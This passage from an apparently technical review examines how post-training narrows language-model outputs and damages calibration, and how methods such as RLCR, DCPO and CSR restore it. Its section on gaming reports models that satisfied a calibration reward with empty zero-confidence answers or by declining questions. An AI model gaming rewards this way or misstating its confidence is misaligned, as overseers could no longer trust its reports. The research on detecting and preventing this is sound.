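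Some of this skill could come from recognising questions that any model would find hard. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data, and found each predictor somewhat better at forecasting its own model's success than the other model's. But these were base models, and the researchers retrained the whole network along with the extra output. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own errors, but not that this information survives preference tuning.

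Tan and colleagues have more direct evidence about tuned models. They ran a tuned model and its base model on the same questions and replies, and fitted a linear map from one model's final hidden state $h^{\text{tuned}}$ to the other's:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=W\,h^{\text{tuned}}+b$$

The matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ are fitted to minimize the squared difference between the mapped state and the real base state. This requires questions but no correct answers. At test time, the base model's output layer converts the mapped state into token probabilities, and the confidence is the average of these probabilities over the reply. The method does not change the tuned model's answers.

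For OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. The map reduced these to 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031. It also worked about as well on unfamiliar datasets, where temperature scaling had failed, as on the ones used to fit it. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information, since a simple linear transformation can recover it.

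The map could lower ECE just by reducing every confidence by a suitable amount. The Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the mapped scores for OLMo 2 had a Brier score of 0.197, and temperature scaling with known answers reached 0.194, so the hidden states showed no visible advantage over the ordinary output. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same ECE under both methods (0.034 with the map and 0.031 with scaling), but its Brier score was 0.150 with the map and 0.202 with scaling. Most of that gap must come from better separation, because calibration was almost equal. For that model and exam, the hidden states contained information about errors that a single temperature couldn't extract from the token probabilities. The other two models can't be compared this way because temperature scaling left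 them with a much higher ECE on MMLU than the map did.

This method requires the weights of both models, so outsiders who can reach a model only through a provider's interface can't use it. Tan and colleagues also tested mainly short factual questions, and they leave open whether the method works for long answers and complex reasoning.

A reasoning model with a very narrow output distribution can still have high entropy through more of its layers than its base model does. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) applied the output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a provisional distribution over next tokens at each depth. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the entropy of this distribution fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, but in the version trained with reinforcement learning it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere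 between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math 7B showed the same pattern.

The evidence doesn't establish that this late fall in entropy reflects hidden uncertainty that an overseer could read. Entropy in the middle layers may be high partly because those layers hold information in a form that the output layer wasn't trained to decode. Meng and colleagues tested whether the timing of the fall was related to correctness only on answers from base models, and there a later fall went with a *better* chance of being right. Accuracy rose from 17% among the answers whose entropy fell earliest to 41% among those whose entropy fell latest. The measure was still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6, which Meng and colleagues describe as near chance.

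### Retraining a tuned model

When no temperature works well, a developer can train the model a little further. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, asked when this can restore calibration without costing accuracy. Their answer depends on the highest accuracy that a model can reach while staying perfectly calibrated:

$$a^*=\max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{ACC}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{ECE}(\theta)=0$$

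where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ is in what they call the calibratable regime, where it could become perfectly calibrated and lose nothing. Above $a^*$ it is in the non-calibratable regime, and some calibration error must remain unless it gives up accuracy. The second claim follows from the definition, so the practical question is where real models lie. Nobody can compute $a^*$ for a real network, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and they infer the regime from what happens when they retrain.

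Xiao and colleagues took four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained with RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned each for five epochs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the ordinary SFT loss on the correct letter. Expected calibration error on new questions of the same kinds fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, while accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. Temperature scaling left errors of 6–11%. Win rates on general chat benchmarks hardly changed, so the models kept most of the gains from preference tuning. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that preference-tuned models are usually in the calibratable regime.

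A more aggressive version also trained the models on the text of the questions. With an added penalty for calibration error, accuracy rose to between 60% and 85%, but ECE was higher in all four models than with the gentler method. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. Training on the penalty alone produced a model that guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

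How well the gentler method transferred to a separate set of school science questions depended on the model. It gave much lower errors than temperature scaling for OLMo 2 (2% against 12%) and Mistral (4% against 10%), equal errors for the Llama model, and slightly higher errors for Vicuna.

It is debatable how far this supports the view that the information survives. Retraining used thousands of correct answers, so it could have taught the models new confidence levels instead of recovering the old ones. The small change in accuracy suggests that the models learned few new facts, but a model can learn how often it is right without learning any new facts. The result fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues at least as well, since the repair consisted of training the models on log loss again. Xiao and colleagues also deliberately chose badly calibrated models and left out Meta's own tuned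 version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had decent calibration in their tests. Post-training evidently doesn't always damage calibration enough to need this kind of repair.

### What the remaining entropy tracks

A tuned model has less entropy per token, but the remaining entropy may be more informative. Cheng and colleagues argue this based on comparing base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They drew 100 samples for each of 100 prompts on each of four tasks: maths, coding, sentence completion and story writing.

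Length complicates any such comparison because tuned models generally write more. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the entire output, including the uncertainty about where it stops. This equals the expected sum of the entropies at each step:

$$H(N,Y_{1:N}\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}H(Z_t\mid G_t,X)\Big]$$

Entropy per token fell after post-training in every comparison. In maths, Llama's branching factor went from 5.3 to 1.5. A text's total entropy doesn't have to fall too, because a longer text adds up entropy over more tokens. For Gemma's stories, the total rose by 29% when the researchers counted the top 100 tokens, but barely changed when they counted the top 5,000.

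They then tested how well entropy per token predicts differences in meaning among the samples. To measure those differences, they used a separate model to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and averaged the distance between these lists over all pairs of samples. In a regression that controlled for task, length, prompt and model family, the slope on entropy was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. With the top 5,000 tokens, the slopes were 0.56 and 2.06. The slope was also steeper after tuning when they used other measures of diversity.

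These slopes are on a log-odds scale, so if $D$ is the average distance, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy is associated with a doubling of $D/(1-D)$ in base models and a rise of about 7.5 times in tuned ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models convert token uncertainty into variety of meaning more efficiently. The steeper slope may instead reflect the narrower range of entropies in tuned models, whose branching factors run from 1.0 to 3.1 in the main experiment, against 1.2 to 9.5 for base models. If tuning reduces the spread of entropy more than the spread of differences in meaning, the slope will rise for that reason alone. Either way, small differences in token entropy deserve more attention in a tuned model than in a base model.

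This is only indirect evidence about oversight, though. Cheng and colleagues measured diversity, not whether a model's uncertainty tracks its errors, and they say that entropy doesn't directly capture factual accuracy. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time, with low token entropy, would still fit their regression. At equal entropy and length, tuned models' samples were also less varied in meaning than base models'. The experiment didn't test what token entropy can add when all the samples agree.

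### Always answering "probably"

There is a case for wanting an assistant's samples to be narrow, although all these repairs treat narrow probabilities as damage. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and what the model has learned makes the claim 80% likely. If the model expresses its doubt through sampling, it says "yes" on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest. Each user sees only one run, so one in five gets a flat "no" even though the evidence leans the other way. A better assistant would say "probably" every time, so its samples would all agree and the user could see its doubt in the wording.

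On this argument, low entropy is a sign that training has worked, but it can lead an overseer to misread an honest model. The model might have a 0.99 chance of writing the token "probably" but only 0.8 confidence in the claim. Semantic entropy would be zero. Temperature scaling couldn't recover the 0.8, because raising the temperature shifts probability to other wordings, such as "likely" or "I think so", and their share has no fixed relation to the chance that the claim is true. The overseer would have to judge the model's confidence from the hedge instead.

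The argument doesn't cover every use of a model. A user who asks for ten story ideas or a random number wants variety, which the word "probably" can't provide. An agent can't hedge an action either, since it either deletes a file or leaves it alone. Unless the developer has given the agent a way to report doubt, the distribution over its choices may be the only outward sign of that doubt.

Figures that Tan and colleagues collected for OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA offer a little support for the idea that training moves doubt into the model's wording. Across SFT, DPO and RLVR, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.16 to 0.20 and then 0.21, while the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.23 and then 0.21. Tan and colleagues attribute the unevenness of stated confidence to its heavy dependence on how well a model follows instructions, so the improvement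 may mean only that the later versions were better at giving a number when asked. An error of 0.21 is still large, as one might expect when training rewards correct answers and ignores stated confidence.

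## The view that calibrated confidence must be rewarded in training

Results from 2023 suggested that an overseer could get usable confidence from a tuned model by asking for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models trained on human feedback for an answer and the probability that it was right, then compared the stated probability with the model's own probability for the answer. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.078 with its own probability and 0.024 with the stated one. On science exam questions, the two errors were close, at 0.219 and 0.201, but the error with stated probabilities fell to 0.056 when the researchers asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and used the top one.

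Most commercial providers didn't release token probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated the model's own probability by drawing ten samples. The results therefore show only that stated confidence did better than agreement among ten samples, and there were exceptions. With stated confidence, Claude 1's ECE on the science questions rose from 0.216 to 0.265, and its stated confidence was also less useful for identifying which trivia answers to trust. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, even GPT-4 with four guesses had an error of 0.198.

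None of these models had been trained with a reward for stating accurate confidence, so their developers had no particular reason to expect it. Asking a model for its confidence can fail completely after RLVR. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a reward only for correct answers, then asked for its confidence. It stated 90% or more for almost every answer but was right 63% of the time, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

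Supporters of rewarding confidence directly argue that the loss of calibration is a predictable result of the reward. Under RLVR, a wrong answer earns zero whether the model calls it a guess or a certainty. Pre-training used a proper scoring rule and reward training does not, so they propose adding one to the reward. Operators would then not need to fit a temperature for each new kind of question, and the model would state its uncertainty where users can read it.

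### A score that favours the honest number

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer stated with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one stated with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one stated with zero confidence earns 0.

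Suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. That average is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In the earlier example, where A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, answering A with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36. Answering A with 98% confidence earns about 0.22, and answering B with a calibrated 40% earns 0.16. Under plain RLVR, answering A would earn 0.6 on average whatever confidence the model stated.

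This reward doesn't reverse the narrowing of outputs. A model that sampled A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and reported its honest confidence in each, would earn an average reward of 0.28, less than if it always answered A. If it always answered A, an overseer who measures agreement among samples would see no doubt, while one who reads the stated confidence would see 60%. RLCR therefore moves the model's doubt from variation among its samples to the wording of each answer, as in the case of the assistant that always says "probably".

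The choice of scoring rule matters because some proper rules make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest model earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A model could earn zero instead by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its penalties are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough to outweigh them. The Brier score meets the condition with equal weights. The logarithmic score can't meet it with any finite weight, because its penalty for a confident error has no limit.

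### What the trained models learned

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question and removed one or both of the relevant ones in two thirds of the cases, so that the model would often lack what it needed. They trained on 20,000 examples and then tested on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

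| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probabilities of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, second model trained to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
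| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Training on maths problems with RLCR instead of RLVR reduced expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

The third row weakens the claim that confidence must be rewarded. The RLVR model's token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so they still helped to tell good answers from bad, even though they were far too high. On the maths problems, a separate judging model also ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's clearest advantage in ranking was on questions unlike those in training.

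Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the written analysis.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an already tuned Llama 3 8B model answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They treated each answer as fixed and rewarded only the confidence rating. They could safely use the logarithmic score because the model could not gain reward by changing its answer. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy held steady at 63%.

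The same study compared this with a probe on the model's hidden states, trained on the same kind of right-or-wrong labels. The probe had an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. Agreement among samples, which requires no training, reached an AUROC of 0.821. Much of what the reward trained the model to express could thus already be read from hidden states or sample agreement, which supports the view that the information remains after tuning. The reward somewhat improved ranking and put a number in the reply itself, using a few extra tokens.

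### When a reward model does the judging

RLHF makes the problem harder because the reward comes from a model of human preferences, which may itself rate confident answers higher. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave several reward models two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. The reward models tended to rate the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the underlying answer. Stated confidence was also higher in models trained with RLHF or DPO than in the SFT versions they came from.

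This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' results. They compared stated confidence with agreement among samples in the same tuned models, and didn't measure stated confidence before tuning. Stated confidence can become less calibrated during RLHF and still be better calibrated than sample agreement afterwards.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

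$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for the answer with the confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence. A stated confidence of 0.9 raises the reward by 0.4 if the answer scores 0.5 above the average, and lowers it by 0.4 if the answer scores 0.5 below.

Both corrections lowered ECE in the study's own tests. The first reduced a Llama 3 8B model's ECE on grade-school maths by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. But the formula isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward changes linearly with $s$, so the model does best by reporting 1 for any answer it expects to score above average and 0 for any other, and has no incentive to report an intermediate confidence such as 60%.

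Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that neither correction to RLHF helped much on TriviaQA. ECE was 0.326 with the first and 0.361 with the second, compared with 0.346 for their untrained model. Their own method had an advantage because it was trained on TriviaQA with known answers, which the corrections don't require. The comparison still suggests that a preference score is a weak substitute for checking whether the answer is right.

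### Whether calibration costs accuracy

The derivation for RLCR describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions along the way. If $J_{\text{acc}}$ is expected accuracy and $J_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibration objective, they show that

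$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar q}\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,q)$$

The left side is negative when a step that improves one objective harms the other. On the right, $\ell$ is the calibration loss and $\bar q$ is the model's average confidence on the question. The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive when the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. When both are positive, the right side is negative.

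Intuitively, training changes how often the model produces whole outputs, so the quickest way to lower average confidence is to make the most confident outputs rarer. Those outputs are also the most likely to be right. The result depends on two simplifications. First, it describes a single step, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about RLCR's optimum, where the model keeps its best answer and changes only its stated confidence. Second, the gradient treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, although an overconfident model could also close the gap between confidence and accuracy by answering better.

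Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence is a blend of whether this particular answer was right and how many of the eight attempts at the problem were right. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model that had already been through post-training, and averaged the results over five sets of competition maths problems:

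| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| No further training, stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLVR, stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

When both models had to state their confidence, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than RLVR. It was behind only on the two sets from AIME, a hard competition, where it scored 32.8% against 40.0% and 24.1% against 28.3%. On the three easier sets, it was ahead by 1.6 to 3 points. Ma and colleagues present the loss as about four points, but they are comparing RLCR with an RLVR model that didn't have to state its confidence.

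The $p^2$ in the derivation may explain this pattern. A small increase in $p$ raises the expected reward $2p$ times as much under RLCR as under RLVR. That factor is only 0.4 for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, but 1.6 for one that it solves 80% of the time. RLCR may therefore shift effort towards problems that the model already solves often. Nobody has tested this directly, and the AIME sets are small.

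Separating the two rewards helped. Without the separation, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%. On a set of recent programming problems, DCPO's accuracy was 31.4%, close to RLVR's 32.0% and well above RLCR's 26.7%, and its calibration error was slightly lower than RLCR's.

DCPO's confidence reward penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence $q$ and a target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right 60% of the time, the expected gap between $q$ and correctness is $0.6-0.2q$, which is smallest at $q=1$. The target also includes the average correctness over eight attempts, which brings it closer to 0.6. But a version that used only the correctness of the individual answer had an ECE of 0.138, barely worse than the full method. At least in this setting, having some penalty for misplaced confidence mattered more than using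 a proper scoring rule.

The table gives mixed support to the claim that RLVR makes calibration worse. ECE fell after RLVR for both token probabilities and stated confidence, partly because accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues base their claim on a measure that counts only overconfidence, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their published formula, this measure is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet 0.362 is well above the 0.248 they report for ECE. Their comparison between training methods is safer to rely on than their account of what RLVR did.

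### Rewarding the pattern of agreement

A model's stated confidence depends on wording, and training may improve the stated number without changing how the model answers. Yu and colleagues looked for this weakness in a Llama model they had trained with RLCR. Even for a single fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different confidence values. Samples that gave the same answer also stated different confidences. In one case, three samples correctly named the song "Take It Easy", but each stated a different confidence.

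Some of this variation may be legitimate, since two lines of reasoning can support the same answer to different degrees. When Damani and colleagues held both the reasoning and the answer fixed in their own model and asked for the confidence repeatedly, it usually varied little. It varied much more across fresh lines of reasoning. A single reply therefore gives an operator a noisy reading, and averaging over several replies loses the main practical advantage of stated confidence, which is that it needs only one.

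Yu and colleagues' alternative, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), asks for no number and trains the agreement among samples to be informative. The model answers each question eight times. Each sample earns the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, plus a weight $\lambda$ times

$$c\,a+(1-c)(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the share of the other seven samples that give the same answer. A right sample earns more when others agree with it, and a wrong one earns more when they don't. Suppose five samples are right and three are wrong. If the three wrong ones all match, each agrees with two of the other seven and earns $5/7$, or 0.71, from this term. If they all differ, each earns 1. Training should therefore break up shared mistakes, which are the errors that an overseer who relies on sampling can't see.

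After training, the overseer computes semantic entropy over 16 samples as usual and converts it into a confidence score. Yu and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and averaged the results over that set and three others. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | agreement among samples | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| RLVR | agreement among samples | 0.186 | 0.767 |
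| Rewarding Doubt | stated | 0.197 | 0.777 |
| RLCR | stated | 0.163 | 0.702 |
| CSR | agreement among samples | 0.108 | 0.834 |

The starting model labelled "Base" in the study is Meta's instruct version, which had already been through post-training, so the first row doesn't show how calibrated the model was before any tuning. Plain RLVR barely changed ECE for this model or for the Qwen and Mistral models in the study. CSR mostly corrected calibration errors that existed before this experiment's RLVR, so its success is evidence that rewarding calibrated confidence works, but not that RLVR caused the problem.

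The comparison with RLCR is somewhat unfair to RLCR. Yu and colleagues trained it with supporting paragraphs in the prompt, as in its original format, but tested it without them. They also scored it on one answer per question, while CSR used 16. CSR's 16 short answers together still took fewer tokens than RLCR's single reasoned one (664 against 785 on average), but CSR also needs a second model to decide which answers match, which takes 120 comparisons per question. A word-overlap test that needs little compute can replace those comparisons with almost no loss of calibration, though it ranks answers less well when they are full sentences.

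On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8% with RLVR, but only to 27.0% with CSR. One possible reason is that $\lambda$ in CSR's reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 over training. Suppose that only one of eight samples for a hard question is right and the seven wrong ones all differ. The right sample agrees with no others and receives a reward of 1, while each wrong sample receives $\lambda$. Late in training, when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the correct answer therefore receives less reward than the wrong ones, and the update makes it less likely. When Yu and colleagues dropped the correctness term, accuracy fell to about 3%.

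### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

Rewarding calibrated confidence requires questions with checkable answers, so the method is most valuable if what the model learns carries over to questions that nobody can check. The evidence so far shows that models' ranking of answers by confidence transfers better than their calibration.

RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six unfamiliar sets. The latter is much lower than RLVR's 0.46, but still high enough to mislead an operator who sends answers with confidence below 0.8 to a reviewer. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model could also assign high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. RLCR's AUROC fell only from 0.69 on HotpotQA to 0.68 on the unfamiliar sets.

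After Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on trivia, its calibration improved greatly on medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE barely changed (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. An operator could still use such confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, but would need some known answers from the new field to set a threshold.

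CSR also improved Llama's calibration mostly on HotpotQA, its training set, where ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.098. On the other three datasets, average ECE fell only from 0.132 to 0.111, while average AUROC rose from about 0.76 to 0.81. Across all three model families, CSR had the best AUROC in eight of nine tests on unfamiliar datasets. All of these tests used short factual questions, so the results provide little evidence about long answers or code.

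### Agents

Many next steps can be acceptable for an agent, so it is often more useful to predict whether the whole task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence at every step and scored that confidence by whether the attempt eventually succeeded. The main live tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands.

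Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. A control model trained only to write its confidence in the right format stayed at 0.43, so the scoring rule caused the drop. But much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run much longer, and the model's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Reporting 6% confidence at every step would have given an even lower ECE.

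The first three steps of each attempt are better evidence that the model learned something more. Among the tenth of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with an overall success rate of 20%. The training didn't noticeably reduce the agent's success at the tasks.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that such scores usually mix together: recognising which tasks are too hard, and recognising that the current attempt is going wrong. In ALFWorld, the gain was in the first ability. Training brought no significant improvement in telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the second ability improved somewhat in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full episode. An agent trained this way can help an overseer decide at the start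 which tasks to hand to a person. It is much less help in deciding when to interrupt, which matters more if the agent could delete files halfway through.

In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did before training, in all three environments tested. After training, stated confidence was the better signal, and low entropy slightly predicted *failure* in two of the environments, with an AUROC of 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in a simulated web shop. The training also rewarded the model for copying recorded actions, so the confidence reward may not have caused the change. Either way, an operator who trains stated confidence can't assume that an existing monitor based on token probabilities will keep working.

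A step's position in the attempt can also make a confidence score look better than it is. On the same recordings, a predictor that used only the step's position and the output's length outperformed the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Some of the trained signal remained after Hathidara removed the effect of both, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81.

### Gaming and later training

A model can satisfy a calibration reward without becoming more useful. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, their model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. This gave it a perfect ECE of 0.00, but its accuracy was also zero. The logarithmic version of RLCR led to the same behavior in a toy task that involved guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, while the Brier version kept making real guesses and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic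 version didn't collapse in this way, and its accuracy of 59.5% was only slightly below the Brier version's. A flaw in a reward can therefore go unnoticed until the questions are hard enough.

Holding the answer fixed removes the direct incentive to cheat, but the same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so training one can still change the other. When Yu and colleagues applied Rewarding Doubt to a Mistral model, it declined to answer 28% of the questions in one unfamiliar set. Its accuracy on that set was 19%, compared with 42% for the starting model, though the two models used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Bani-Harouni and colleagues saw no such loss of accuracy in their own tests.

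The stated confidence is also only as reliable as the grader, because the scoring rule makes the model state the probability that the grader will mark the answer right. For a maths problem with a known solution, that is nearly the same as the probability that the answer is right. For an essay that a reward model grades, "80%" would mean an 80% chance of approval, so a wrong but persuasive answer would warrant a high number.

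It is not yet known how long the gains last under further training. Damani and colleagues tested one change in the order of training, adding a calibration reward after RLVR had finished and applying it only to the analysis and the confidence. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, close to RLCR's 0.03, but AUROC was 0.53 compared with RLCR's 0.69, so the late addition mostly taught the model a suitable average level of confidence. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point because its outputs have already narrowed.

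That experiment did not test the opposite order, in which a developer calibrates a model and then trains it further for something else. There is reason to expect some loss of calibration. A later round of plain RLVR wouldn't reward accurate stated confidence, so nothing would keep it accurate, and RLHF could push it upwards if the reward model shares the bias that Leng and colleagues found. A developer could keep the calibration reward in every later stage, or at least measure calibration again after each one.

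## What causes outputs to narrow

To prevent narrowing, a developer has to know what causes it. The training objective may favour a narrow distribution, in which case more thorough training makes the narrowing worse. Raters may prefer familiar text, in which case the problem would lie in the data. Or the algorithm that updates the weights may concentrate probability more than the objective requires, and a small change to the code might fix that. There is evidence for each cause, but for different kinds of post-training.

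The effect can be large, as Cheng and colleagues' branching factors showed, and it persists. *PRISM* (October 2026) describes repetition in open-ended writing, similar answers from different companies' models, and reasoning tasks where repeated solution patterns limit the benefit of drawing more samples.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward alone unavoidably leads to what they called distribution collapse. The penalty that RLHF usually adds for moving away from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical:

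$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, $R(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a new distribution:

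$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is highest when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which explains the title of the 2022 paper. DPO aims at the same optimum.

For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(R(A)-R(B))/\beta}$$

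Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The table shows the probability of A at the optimum for three pairs of rewards:

| $\beta$ | A earns 1, B earns 0 | A earns 0.6 on average, B earns 0.4 | A and B earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.01 | above 99.999% | above 99.999% | 60% |

The middle column is the two-answer example from earlier, in which A is right on 60% of the questions that the model cannot tell apart. A's probability should stay at 60% to be calibrated, but at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum raises it to 92%. A $\beta$ of about 0.06 would raise it from 60% to 98%, as assumed in the bridge example.

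Developers often use much weaker penalties than that. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that strength, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. They conclude that even unlimited computing power and perfect optimization would often produce a narrow model, because a narrow model is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

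The same formula supports a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct and seems to contradict the point above, but a probability above zero can still be too small to help an overseer. In the first column of the table, B has a probability of 0.003% at $\beta=0.1$, so an overseer who drew ten samples per question would see B on about one question in 3,300.

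GX-Chen and colleagues found that the optimum can be broad or narrow with either order of the two distributions inside the KL penalty, although some developers swap them to preserve more variety. The breadth depends more on the penalty's weight $\beta$, the differences between rewards, and how likely each answer was to begin with.

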